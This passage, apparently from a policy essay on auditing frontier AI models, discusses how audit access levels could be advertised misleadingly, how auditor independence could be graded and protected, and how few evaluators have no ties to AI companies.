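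A developer could advertise a level 1 audit as proof of safety, just as companies advertise certificates for their management systems. Few customers would know that the scale goes up to 4, or that a company can still mislead its auditor at level 1. The levels also mostly measure how deeply an auditor looked, so a consultancy with a large contract to sell the developer's products could in principle reach level 2, while an unpaid critic with poor access could not.

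Brundage and colleagues deal with independence separately, through disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also want conclusions to expire when a model or its safeguards change. Reports could print the level next to an independence grade, such as the one Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed. Readers would then know how much the auditor saw and who controlled the auditor, but not whether the criteria were good.

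### Experts without ties

All of these schemes need people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them, and there are few such people. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors who come from AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people best able to find hidden faults, which could make audits less effective.

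Some rules would exclude fewer experts than others. A former OpenAI engineer with no remaining shares could assess Google straight away and OpenAI after a year or two. Someone who still holds shares could advise a team on where to look, but not choose the tests or sign the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could combine their skills where no single one has enough. This would also mean that people with different ties work together.

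These compromises work less well when nearly everyone on a team comes from the same few companies, because disclosure forms won't show their shared assumptions about what counts as dangerous. Training new evaluators in universities and public institutes would widen the pool, but it would take years. In the meantime, a fund or an insurer could pay evaluators enough that they did not need to hope for a job at the company they were judging.
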